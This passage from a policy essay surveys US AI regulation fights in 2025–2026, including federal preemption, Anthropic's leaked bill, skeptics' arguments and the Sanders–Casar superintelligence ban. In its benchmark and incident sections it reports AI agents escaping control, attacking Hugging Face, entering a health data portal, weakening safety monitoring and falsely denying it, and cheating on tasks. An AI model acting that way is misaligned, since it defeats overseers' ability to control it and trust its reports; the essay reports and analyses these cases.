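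The order may still have discouraged states from passing or keeping strict laws. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI systems that make important decisions about people. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

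### The federal proposals of 2026

The White House published recommendations for a national AI law on 20 March 2026. They would override state AI laws but keep generally applicable laws and some protections for children. They would also let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. Groups with different priorities rejected the recommendations. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI safety among other issues, called the plan "Mad Max for the AI industry" (MacKenzie, *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*). The Consumer Federation of America welcomed the stated aim of protecting people from AI scams, but thought the position on preemption outweighed that aim (Winters, *Quick React*, 2026).

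A more serious offer followed in June, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had favoured more oversight, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years but, unlike the moratorium, offered something in return by requiring audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. LawAI called it a true compromise that all sides disliked.

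Critics of the draft federal AI bill had different objections. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the freeze on state protections, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. These objections are compatible, but amending the draft to satisfy one group would not necessarily have satisfied the other.

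In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. States could still protect children, set rules for companies that use AI and enforce their general laws. This preemption would mainly hurt catastrophic-risk advocates, because transparency and incident reporting are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The bill would still allow much of what AI ethics critics want from the states.

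Such an exchange might still be worthwhile if the federal rules were strong enough. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (November 2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation had set out one test, which was whether the government would have the legal authority and expert staff to respond if it learned that a catastrophe was imminent. Under a law like California's, officials might learn of the danger but have no power to act on it. The same text can be a welcome state law but a bad national one, because federal preemption would prevent states from improving on it.

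To get around the problem, Trahan published a plan on 19 November 2026 for "floor preemption", under which states could be stricter than the federal law but not more lenient. Weinberg had argued for a federal floor in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, saying that many states experimenting at once will find ideas that a single regulator would miss. A floor suits a mixed coalition because its members need to agree only on a minimum. But it would not remove the patchwork that Marcus warned about in 2024, and courts would have to decide which laws count as stricter. For instance, New York sets an earlier deadline than California for most incident reports but, unlike California, does not protect whistleblowers.

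### Anthropic's draft bill

The most bitter argument was among people who all considered AI dangerous. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions.

The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the danger came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one. Independent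 evaluators would register with the department, could take payment from the companies they checked, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had worked on SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release even harder to prevent. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. His argument is persuasive because the company that chooses the evaluator also wants a good result. The rule against payments that depend on the result would not help much, since an evaluator that reported a bad result could still lose the next contract.

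Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft put some of the company's published ideas into legislative language at policymakers' request and left out other things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that lawmakers treat a circulated bill as a statement of what its author will accept. Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption clause. On 7 December, Amodei said that he had not read the text, that its preemption language was too broad and that his staff had gone further than intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He added that the company's position on regulation had not changed and that he would join the lobbying himself, in the states and in Washington.

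Marcus appears to have taken no public position on the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft. His view of the states seems unchanged. PulseAugur's undated summary, *Gary Marcus slams White House AI policy as disorganized and weak*, reports that he cited New York's subpoena of OpenAI as an example of states filling a gap left by Washington. A skeptic worried mainly about chatbots and deepfakes had less reason to join the dispute over Anthropic's draft, which did little about those harms and left many state laws on them in place.

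No federal law had replaced the state laws by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think this could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

### Whether blocking is easier than writing

The 99–1 vote and the quarrels of 2026 suggest that a mixed coalition can stop a law more easily than it can write one. To remove the moratorium, its opponents only had to agree that it was worse than leaving the states alone. Marcus could oppose it without accepting Amodei's two-year forecast, and Bannon could do so without sharing Public Citizen's views on corporate power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes the resulting agreement as "deviously simple": no preemption without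 a national framework. The agreement did not settle what the framework should contain. Encode and Anthropic had both opposed the moratorium, but they fell out as soon as Anthropic proposed specific contents.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because passing anything in Congress is hard. LawAI noted before the executive order that a preemption law would probably need enough votes to overcome a filibuster, and that there might be no deal that would satisfy both industry and the other interested groups. Supporters of preemption could not pass their law either, even with the backing of a president and much of the industry. Some of the mixed coalition's apparent strength therefore comes from the fact that blocking a bill in Congress is easier than passing one. Opponents of SB 1047 had a similar advantage. LeCun, Lofgren and OpenAI did not agree on what should replace the bill, but they only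 had to persuade one governor to veto it.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also show that mixed coalitions can write laws, at least in states where legislators are willing. These coalitions succeeded by limiting the laws to disclosure and reporting, which people can support without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. But support fell as the requirements grew. The California Senate passed SB 53 unanimously when it contained only whistleblower protections and a computing cluster, and the bill lost eight votes once it placed obligations on developers.

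Exceptions for particular groups can divide a coalition trying to block preemption. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise nearly separated the defenders of children and artists from the rest of the coalition, and later drafts made similar exceptions. A coalition that wins a vote may also have to win it again a few months later, and a president can issue an executive order without a vote.

Blocking federal preemption also benefits some of its opponents more than others. It preserves dozens of state laws on deepfakes, privacy and discrimination for AI ethics critics. People who share Amodei's expectation that AI could transform the world within a couple of years get only two laws on frontier models, and neither lets a state stop the release of a dangerous model.

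## Doubts about AI progress used as an argument against regulation

In 2024 Yann LeCun used his low expectations of LLMs to argue against one state bill. A year later, two White House advisers cited disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in early August 2025, to argue against the idea that advanced AI was an urgent danger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every topic, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. GPT-5 set benchmark records, but users ran into bugs, and OpenAI shut off its older models without warning before reversing the decision. Fortune (2025) reported that the release did much to make talk of AGI unfashionable in the industry.

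### What Sacks and Krishnan said

David Sacks, an investor and the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto, wrote on X on 9 August that "Doomer narratives were wrong", Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. In the full post, reproduced in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks wrote that the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He saw the opposite happening, with the leading models scoring similarly on benchmarks, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and models starting to specialise.

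Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks was more careful. He wrote that the race was dynamic and "this could change", and he praised the models' progress. He did not propose a law or call for a repeal in his post, but he said he wanted more American open models and feared that corporate and state power might combine to censor people.

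Sacks made his view of regulation clearer elsewhere. In November 2025 he blamed public dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). A month later President Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws. Fortune (2026) describes Trump's approach as deregulatory and reports that Sacks equated calls for better safety infrastructure with deliberately abandoning the AI race.

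Marcus thought less of GPT-5 than Sacks did. He called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", as The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* reported. He does not appear to have answered Sacks or Krishnan directly, but he campaigned against federal preemption before and after their posts. He evidently did not think a disappointing model was a reason to drop AI rules.

People who warn of catastrophic AI risk responded. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, a cautionary forecast of rapid AI progress, called the two advisers' posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Stuart Russell told the same interviewer that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, many people should already be working on the problem.

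Most of those interviewed had moved their forecasts back slightly. When Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen published AI 2027 in April 2025, their median forecasts for AI that can do virtually everything people can were 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. By November they were 2030, 2035 and 2033. They had accepted some of the evidence for slower progress but still wanted the same kinds of rules.

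### From "not near" to "no rules"

Neither adviser set out a full argument from the state of the technology to the administration's policy. It would have to run something like this:

1. The case for regulating advanced AI depends on an imminent, rapid take-off.
2. No take-off is under way.
3. AI creates no other danger that needs new rules.
4. Governments should therefore not add any.

GPT-5 was evidence only about the take-off. Sacks was attacking a scenario that people had actually proposed, since AI 2027 describes AI systems speeding up AI research. But the general argument for existential risk concerns what a system could do once built, however long that takes. Marcus's argument from unreliability does not require a take-off.

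Sacks's own post contained reasons for rules. He wrote that models "must be heavily prompted" and that people had to verify the output, which is a fair reason to want testing before a hospital or a power company relies on one. He also saw competition as a safeguard, because no single company would control the technology. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, treats competition as part of the problem, because it discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. Both views can be right, because competition among several companies makes it less likely that one will monopolise AI but also makes them less likely to stop when one finds something alarming.

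A better argument for waiting is that rules written later will rest on better evidence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) made a version of this argument a month before GPT-5 appeared. It accepted that AI developers would eventually have to deal with existential risk, but argued that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. It cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician, and concluded there was "plenty of time".

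This is a reasonable way to set priorities if the forecast is right, and it doesn't excuse neglect of present harms. But waiting is safe only if the warning comes early enough for legislators to act on it. In California, 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and its much weaker successor taking effect. If a dangerous system were certain to arrive in ten years, a legislature could start in year eight, but someone who sees even a 10% chance of it arriving within two years would want a law now.

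The evidence for "plenty of time" was also soon out of date. *Pacing the Frontier*, published a year after the Brookings commentary, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. This is only what the companies believe, and their employees are not neutral, but a policymaker could no longer treat the possibility as remote.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to change society slowly, but they reach very different policy conclusions. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, uses "normal" to mean comparable to major technologies such as electricity or the internet. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, because companies have to turn a new method into products, and people then have to adopt the products and reorganise their work around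 them.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider themselves AI skeptics, and they were puzzled when GPT-5's poor reception brought them new readers. In September 2025 they explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expected slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's mind about their view. They asked how good people's evidence had been if one product update changed their minds about where AI was heading. The same question applies to Krishnan's claim of "proven wrong".

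They also don't think that slow economic change makes AI safe. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they pointed out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the labour market but thought AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" regulation.

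Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began spreading across the internet, software makers improved browsers and operating systems, issued patches faster, and paid people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this transition was painful, at a time when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

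Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. By these criteria, SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models would have been fairly extraordinary because it was precautionary and placed the burden on developers, although the bill went through the legislature in the ordinary way. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require disclosure, which is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor support.

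They share more with catastrophic-risk advocates than these labels suggest. At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and others spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Narayanan and Kapoor then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the AI 2027 team, and Asterisk published it that November. The table combines that essay with the one from May 2026.

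| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor's position | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Required transparency about safety measures | Support | People outside the companies need to know about capabilities and incidents |
| Independent audits during and after training | Support | Evaluations often miss misbehaviour, so outsiders should keep checking |
| Whistleblower protection and legal safe harbors for researchers | Support | Both encourage safety research and disclosure |
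| Technical expertise in government | Support | Officials need to follow what the industry is doing |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | Support | Developers have not solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend |
| Voluntary tests before release | Tolerate | Defenders could gain time to prepare |
| Export controls on AI chips | Tolerate | Modest, but they buy a few months at most |
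| Licensing and approval of each new model | Oppose | Government control over research and publication would keep growing |
| Limits on open models | Oppose | The methods are widely known, and rivals catch up within months |

A catastrophic-risk advocate could accept every measure in the top half of the table and still find them inadequate, because none of them lets anyone stop the release of a dangerous model. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so a government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would need increasingly intrusive controls, and one technical breakthrough could defeat them all. This is a serious objection to relying on scarcity alone, but a weaker one to a short delay that gives hospitals and power companies time to patch their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restricting access might help in the short run.

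They also concede that governments have been poor at resilience. It requires money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, and by May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on the measures that both sides wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor say one advantage of resilience is that it imposes no costs on AI companies. Marcus might object, as he did to Andrew Ng in 2024, that this leaves society to pay.

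Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", and that keeping AI under control without solving alignment did not seem particularly hard. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which cast doubt on both claims. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an agent with a route to the internet is effectively already deployed, and that ordinary security would have contained it. That may be true, but OpenAI failed to provide that security despite being one of the world's best-funded AI companies.

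In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, now writing with Rishi Bommasani, announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL. They favour a "broad portfolio of defenses" that includes alignment but would make resilience, the most neglected part, central. They also intend to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said little about this because they doubted it would lead to superintelligence, though they admitted their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. They still don't predict an explosion in capability, but they now want early warning of one.

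### What happened to capability and reliability

Benchmark results soon contradicted the view that GPT-5 showed AI progress had stalled. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, was about 5% when Epoch launched that level in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the level saturated.

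The Remote Labor Index is a harder test of whether AI is useful than mathematics problems are, because a computer usually can't check the results of paid work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best score was 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

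Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" research papers by frontier agents. The two benchmarks measure different things, but they partly fit that description, because the best agent still fell short of the professional standard on more than half of the freelance projects. They also show that AI is improving quickly at open-ended work, and a sixteenfold rise in about a year gives legislators little reason to wait.

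Sacks's observation about competition has proved more accurate. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly tied on its broad index of capabilities. But the leading models had all advanced a long way, so the absence of a runaway leader was poor evidence that AI was advancing slowly.

Models also remained unreliable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. In tests in October and November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If a model got 70 out of 100 questions right, a rate of 59% would mean about 18 wrong answers among the other 30, and a rate of 4% would mean about one.

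*Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security start-up Gray Swan, records how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases in a million runs if everyday work resembled the tests, which it may not. The spread between models matters as much as the level, because it suggests that a company's choices in training and design make a large difference. That weakens any claim that LLMs must always be this unreliable and strengthens the case for rules, since a regulator can reasonably ask a company to match what its competitors have achieved.

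Incidents outside such tests are harder to count. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that, besides the attack on Hugging Face, an agent got into the data portal of Australia's public health system. OpenAI then described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported.

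Nobody can use these disclosures to compare companies, because a firm that publishes nothing looks safer than one that publishes 19 cases. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to European regulators as well as to the public. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* contrasts this with recent assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. Incident reporting is among the measures that Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 team all support.

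### Which skeptics still have a reason to join

The record of AI progress weakens the case of skeptics whose advice to governments depended on that progress being slow. The AI company employees whom LeCun rebuked in 2024 now look like the better forecasters. People can still believe, as Marcus does, that LLMs will not lead to general intelligence, but that belief no longer implies that LLMs' abilities will stay modest in the meantime.

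The White House stopped describing AI progress as slow but didn't change its attitude to regulation. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that whoever won "super intelligence" would win (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). The same month he called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. Doubt about AGI had been a convenient argument for the administration's policy, but the policy evidently didn't depend on it.

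Other opponents of regulation were making different arguments by then. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) collected more than 10,000 posts attacking AI safety advocates and traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the industry or the White House. Some posts claimed that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary, and a few accounts on the left dismissed safety fears as industry hype. Johnston looked for accounts that promoted the backlash, so his figures can't show how much skepticism in general has industry backing. The backlash still shows why skeptics who support regulation have to say so explicitly, because opponents can quote their doubts and leave out that support.

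Writing after the Hugging Face attack, Amber Sinha still rejected talk of "superintelligent entities" and described both the panic and the utopian promises about AI as broken metaphors. But he wanted to replace that language to write effective regulation.

Since Marcus first argued that AI is unreliable, the evidence for his argument has grown and companies have given agents more access. That evidence could weaken if every developer matched the lowest rates of guessing and cheating achieved so far. A skeptic concerned mainly with errors might then consider the problem nearly solved, but a catastrophic-risk advocate would want to know whether the agents had stopped cheating or had learned to hide it.

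For now, both groups have good reason to want the results published, as long as the law specifies enough tests. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate of wrong guesses among the four models above and the lowest rate of cheating among the five that Gray Swan tested. An audit that measured only one of these would have made it look like the least or most trustworthy among the models tested, depending on which it measured.

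## Proposed bans on superintelligence and Marcus's opposition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in." This was more drastic than the six-month pause the institute had asked for in 2023. The statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama.

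Capability skeptics could sign this statement more easily than the pause letter. Its preamble said that AI companies aimed to build superintelligence within a decade, and it listed concerns ranging from lost jobs and civil liberties to extinction. Someone who thinks LLMs won't lead to superintelligence could sign it without making any prediction. They might also see little point in signing, because they would expect a ban on superintelligence to leave LLMs unrestricted.

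The institute did not specify which scientists would have to agree or how anyone would establish that the public agreed. These omissions matter far more in a law than in a petition.

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would restrict AI indirectly by stopping the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. That law would have to protect working families, privacy and civil rights as well as the future of humanity, so AI ethics critics and catastrophic-risk advocates each had a reason to support the bill. The bill cited both the pause letter and the 2025 statement. In September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which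 focuses on the dangers of very capable systems.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. They had not yet released the full text when they announced it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so people who reacted that day, including Marcus, had only a press release and a short summary.

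The definition of superintelligence seems to have changed between the bill's summary and the bill as introduced. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have prohibited AI merely as capable as people. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill as introduced covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks. It also covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of its other abilities.

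The bill goes on to ban systems that fall well short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI might do* (2026) quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which is any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. There are six on the list, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. Between them, Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) identify five:

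- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

A separate provision would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047 and SB 53. Stan reports that the pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence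 built despite the ban.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would criminalize both reckless and deliberate violations, and Reason counts the inclusion of reckless ones among its faults.

Reason's main complaint is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. It cites the sponsors' press release of 23 September, which described today's models as able to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from the use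 of AI in research and development. It is debatable whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason's reading of the quoted wording is hard to avoid. The ban on precursors would therefore apply long before superintelligence existed.

The bill's reach depends partly on what "deceive" means. If stating a falsehood confidently is enough, nearly every chatbot deceives. If the model must intend to mislead, a prosecutor would have to prove the intent of a machine that its own makers don't fully understand. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped the technology would bring medical breakthroughs. A narrow drug-design model might well escape the ban, but a broad reading of "deceive" would put most general-purpose assistants at risk.

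### The sponsors' case and the bill's prospects

Sanders and Casar argued mostly from recent events. In their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Temporarily Pause* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped control and hacked other companies' systems. OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped. They added that people had recently used AI to create new viruses, and that the same methods might lead to weapons that could kill tens of millions.

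The sponsors also cited the companies' own promises. Meta and OpenAI had said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could no longer operate a system safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. In the sponsors' view, none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honour these commitments. Marcus had likewise argued for SB 1047 on the grounds that companies don't keep voluntary promises. Casar used a version of the sandwich-shop comparison, calling cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck".

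These incidents are good evidence that companies have lost control of some of their systems. They are weaker evidence for a ban based on intelligence, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed no superhuman abilities. To justify a permanent ban, the sponsors must also assume that control becomes harder as systems become more capable and that nobody will find a remedy. Marcus accepts that later systems may be harder to control, but not that the problem is permanent.

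Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who objected to "playing such games" with a technology that might turn out very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the present course would most likely end in existential catastrophe. He called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future", which supports a long ban more than a permanent one.

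A capability skeptic opposed the bill, and at least one advocate concerned about catastrophic risk from superintelligence declined to endorse it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable AI agreement between Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

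The bill has not become law and was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democratic majorities that take over in January may be more receptive, but Trump could still veto it. Just before it was introduced, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### Marcus's objections

Marcus (2026) published his response, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, within hours of the announcement. He began by saying he was "OK with" a post in which Sanders called for an immediate global pause on advanced AI. He wrote that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, and that the country "certainly" needed an AI agency, as he had told the Senate in 2023. Two of the bill's main parts were therefore close to his own views. A third, federal approval before release, resembled the drug-style testing that he and Michelle Rempel Garner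 had proposed.

Marcus objected to the ban itself, writing that a "permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI" was too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind.

Marcus's complaint about permanence fits his belief that some kind of AI other than LLMs could reach general intelligence and do a great deal of good. The bill doesn't distinguish between methods, so it would forbid a superhuman system built on the explicit rules he favours as well as one built on an LLM. Someone who expects superintelligence to be lethal whatever its design would want the ban to be this broad, but for Marcus it would also block a better alternative to LLMs.

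The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere, but its domestic ban would be unilateral, applying whether or not other countries agreed. Casar knew that some critics, including people in the industry, opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to leave safety to the companies, but Marcus doesn't. A better reply would be that a country loses nothing by falling behind in a race to build something uncontrollable. People who think a superintelligence would turn on its makers can say this with conviction, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the first country to build one might simply benefit.

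Marcus also called the bill "naive about the complexities in benchmarking". He didn't elaborate, but the bill's test is whether a system beats human performance in most domains, and it isn't obvious which humans or which domains should count. An official could use FrontierMath to make the best models of autumn 2026 look superhuman, or the Remote Labor Index to make the same models look rather ordinary. Companies usually want high scores, but a company facing a ban would want its model to score just below the threshold.

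He also worried that the bill would "leave room for authoritarians to play games with the rules". A cabinet department answers to the president, who could, for example, press it to choose tests that would find superintelligence at a hostile company and overlook it at a friendly one. A president who disliked AI could also prolong the pause by never filling the department's posts, while one who liked AI could declare the department ready on the first day. The advisory board would have expertise but no power to overrule anyone.

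His remaining objection was that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers, such as an AI that plans to disempower humanity, "to the exclusion of current risks". He quoted the virologist Angela Rasmussen, who thought it was time to "ban banning things based on hypothetical risks". This is his least convincing point. The sponsors' examples were all recent incidents, and two of the forbidden traits, hacking and deception, are things models already do, although the list of traits came out only later.

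Neglect of present harms is also an odd objection for Marcus to raise. Gebru and her co-authors had raised it against the pause letter, and Zoe Lofgren against SB 1047, but he backed both the letter and the bill. Evidently he doesn't oppose a proposal for that reason alone, but he counts it against one he already thinks goes too far.

Sanders and Casar do not appear to have answered Marcus by name.

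### The wording Marcus preferred

Marcus suggested that the sponsors borrow language from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre's wording, which Marcus quotes, would allow continued work on narrow tools and on systems well below the current frontier in programming, cyber operations and autonomy. Developers could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only if they first "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight are sufficient.

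He liked this because it sets a high bar and gives companies a reason to meet it. A company has a much stronger commercial reason to pay for research into control if it could get permission next year than if it can never get it. The proposal also relies on an independent authority instead of a cabinet department, which partly addresses his worry about authoritarians.

Aguirre's wording doesn't solve the benchmarking problem, because somebody would still have to decide which systems are "significantly below" the frontier and what counts as high assurance. In 2024 California's legislators had found even "reasonable assurance" too much to require. But the wording does change who loses when the tests are poor. Under a ban on superintelligence, the government has to show that a system is too capable, so the developer can go ahead if nobody can measure this. Under Aguirre's wording, the developer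 has to prove that a system is safe, and can't build it if nobody can measure that. The California academics who thought AI risk assessment was unscientific would find this alarming, but a catastrophic-risk advocate would probably consider it the main advantage.

### A boycott and a pause on "incorrigible AI"

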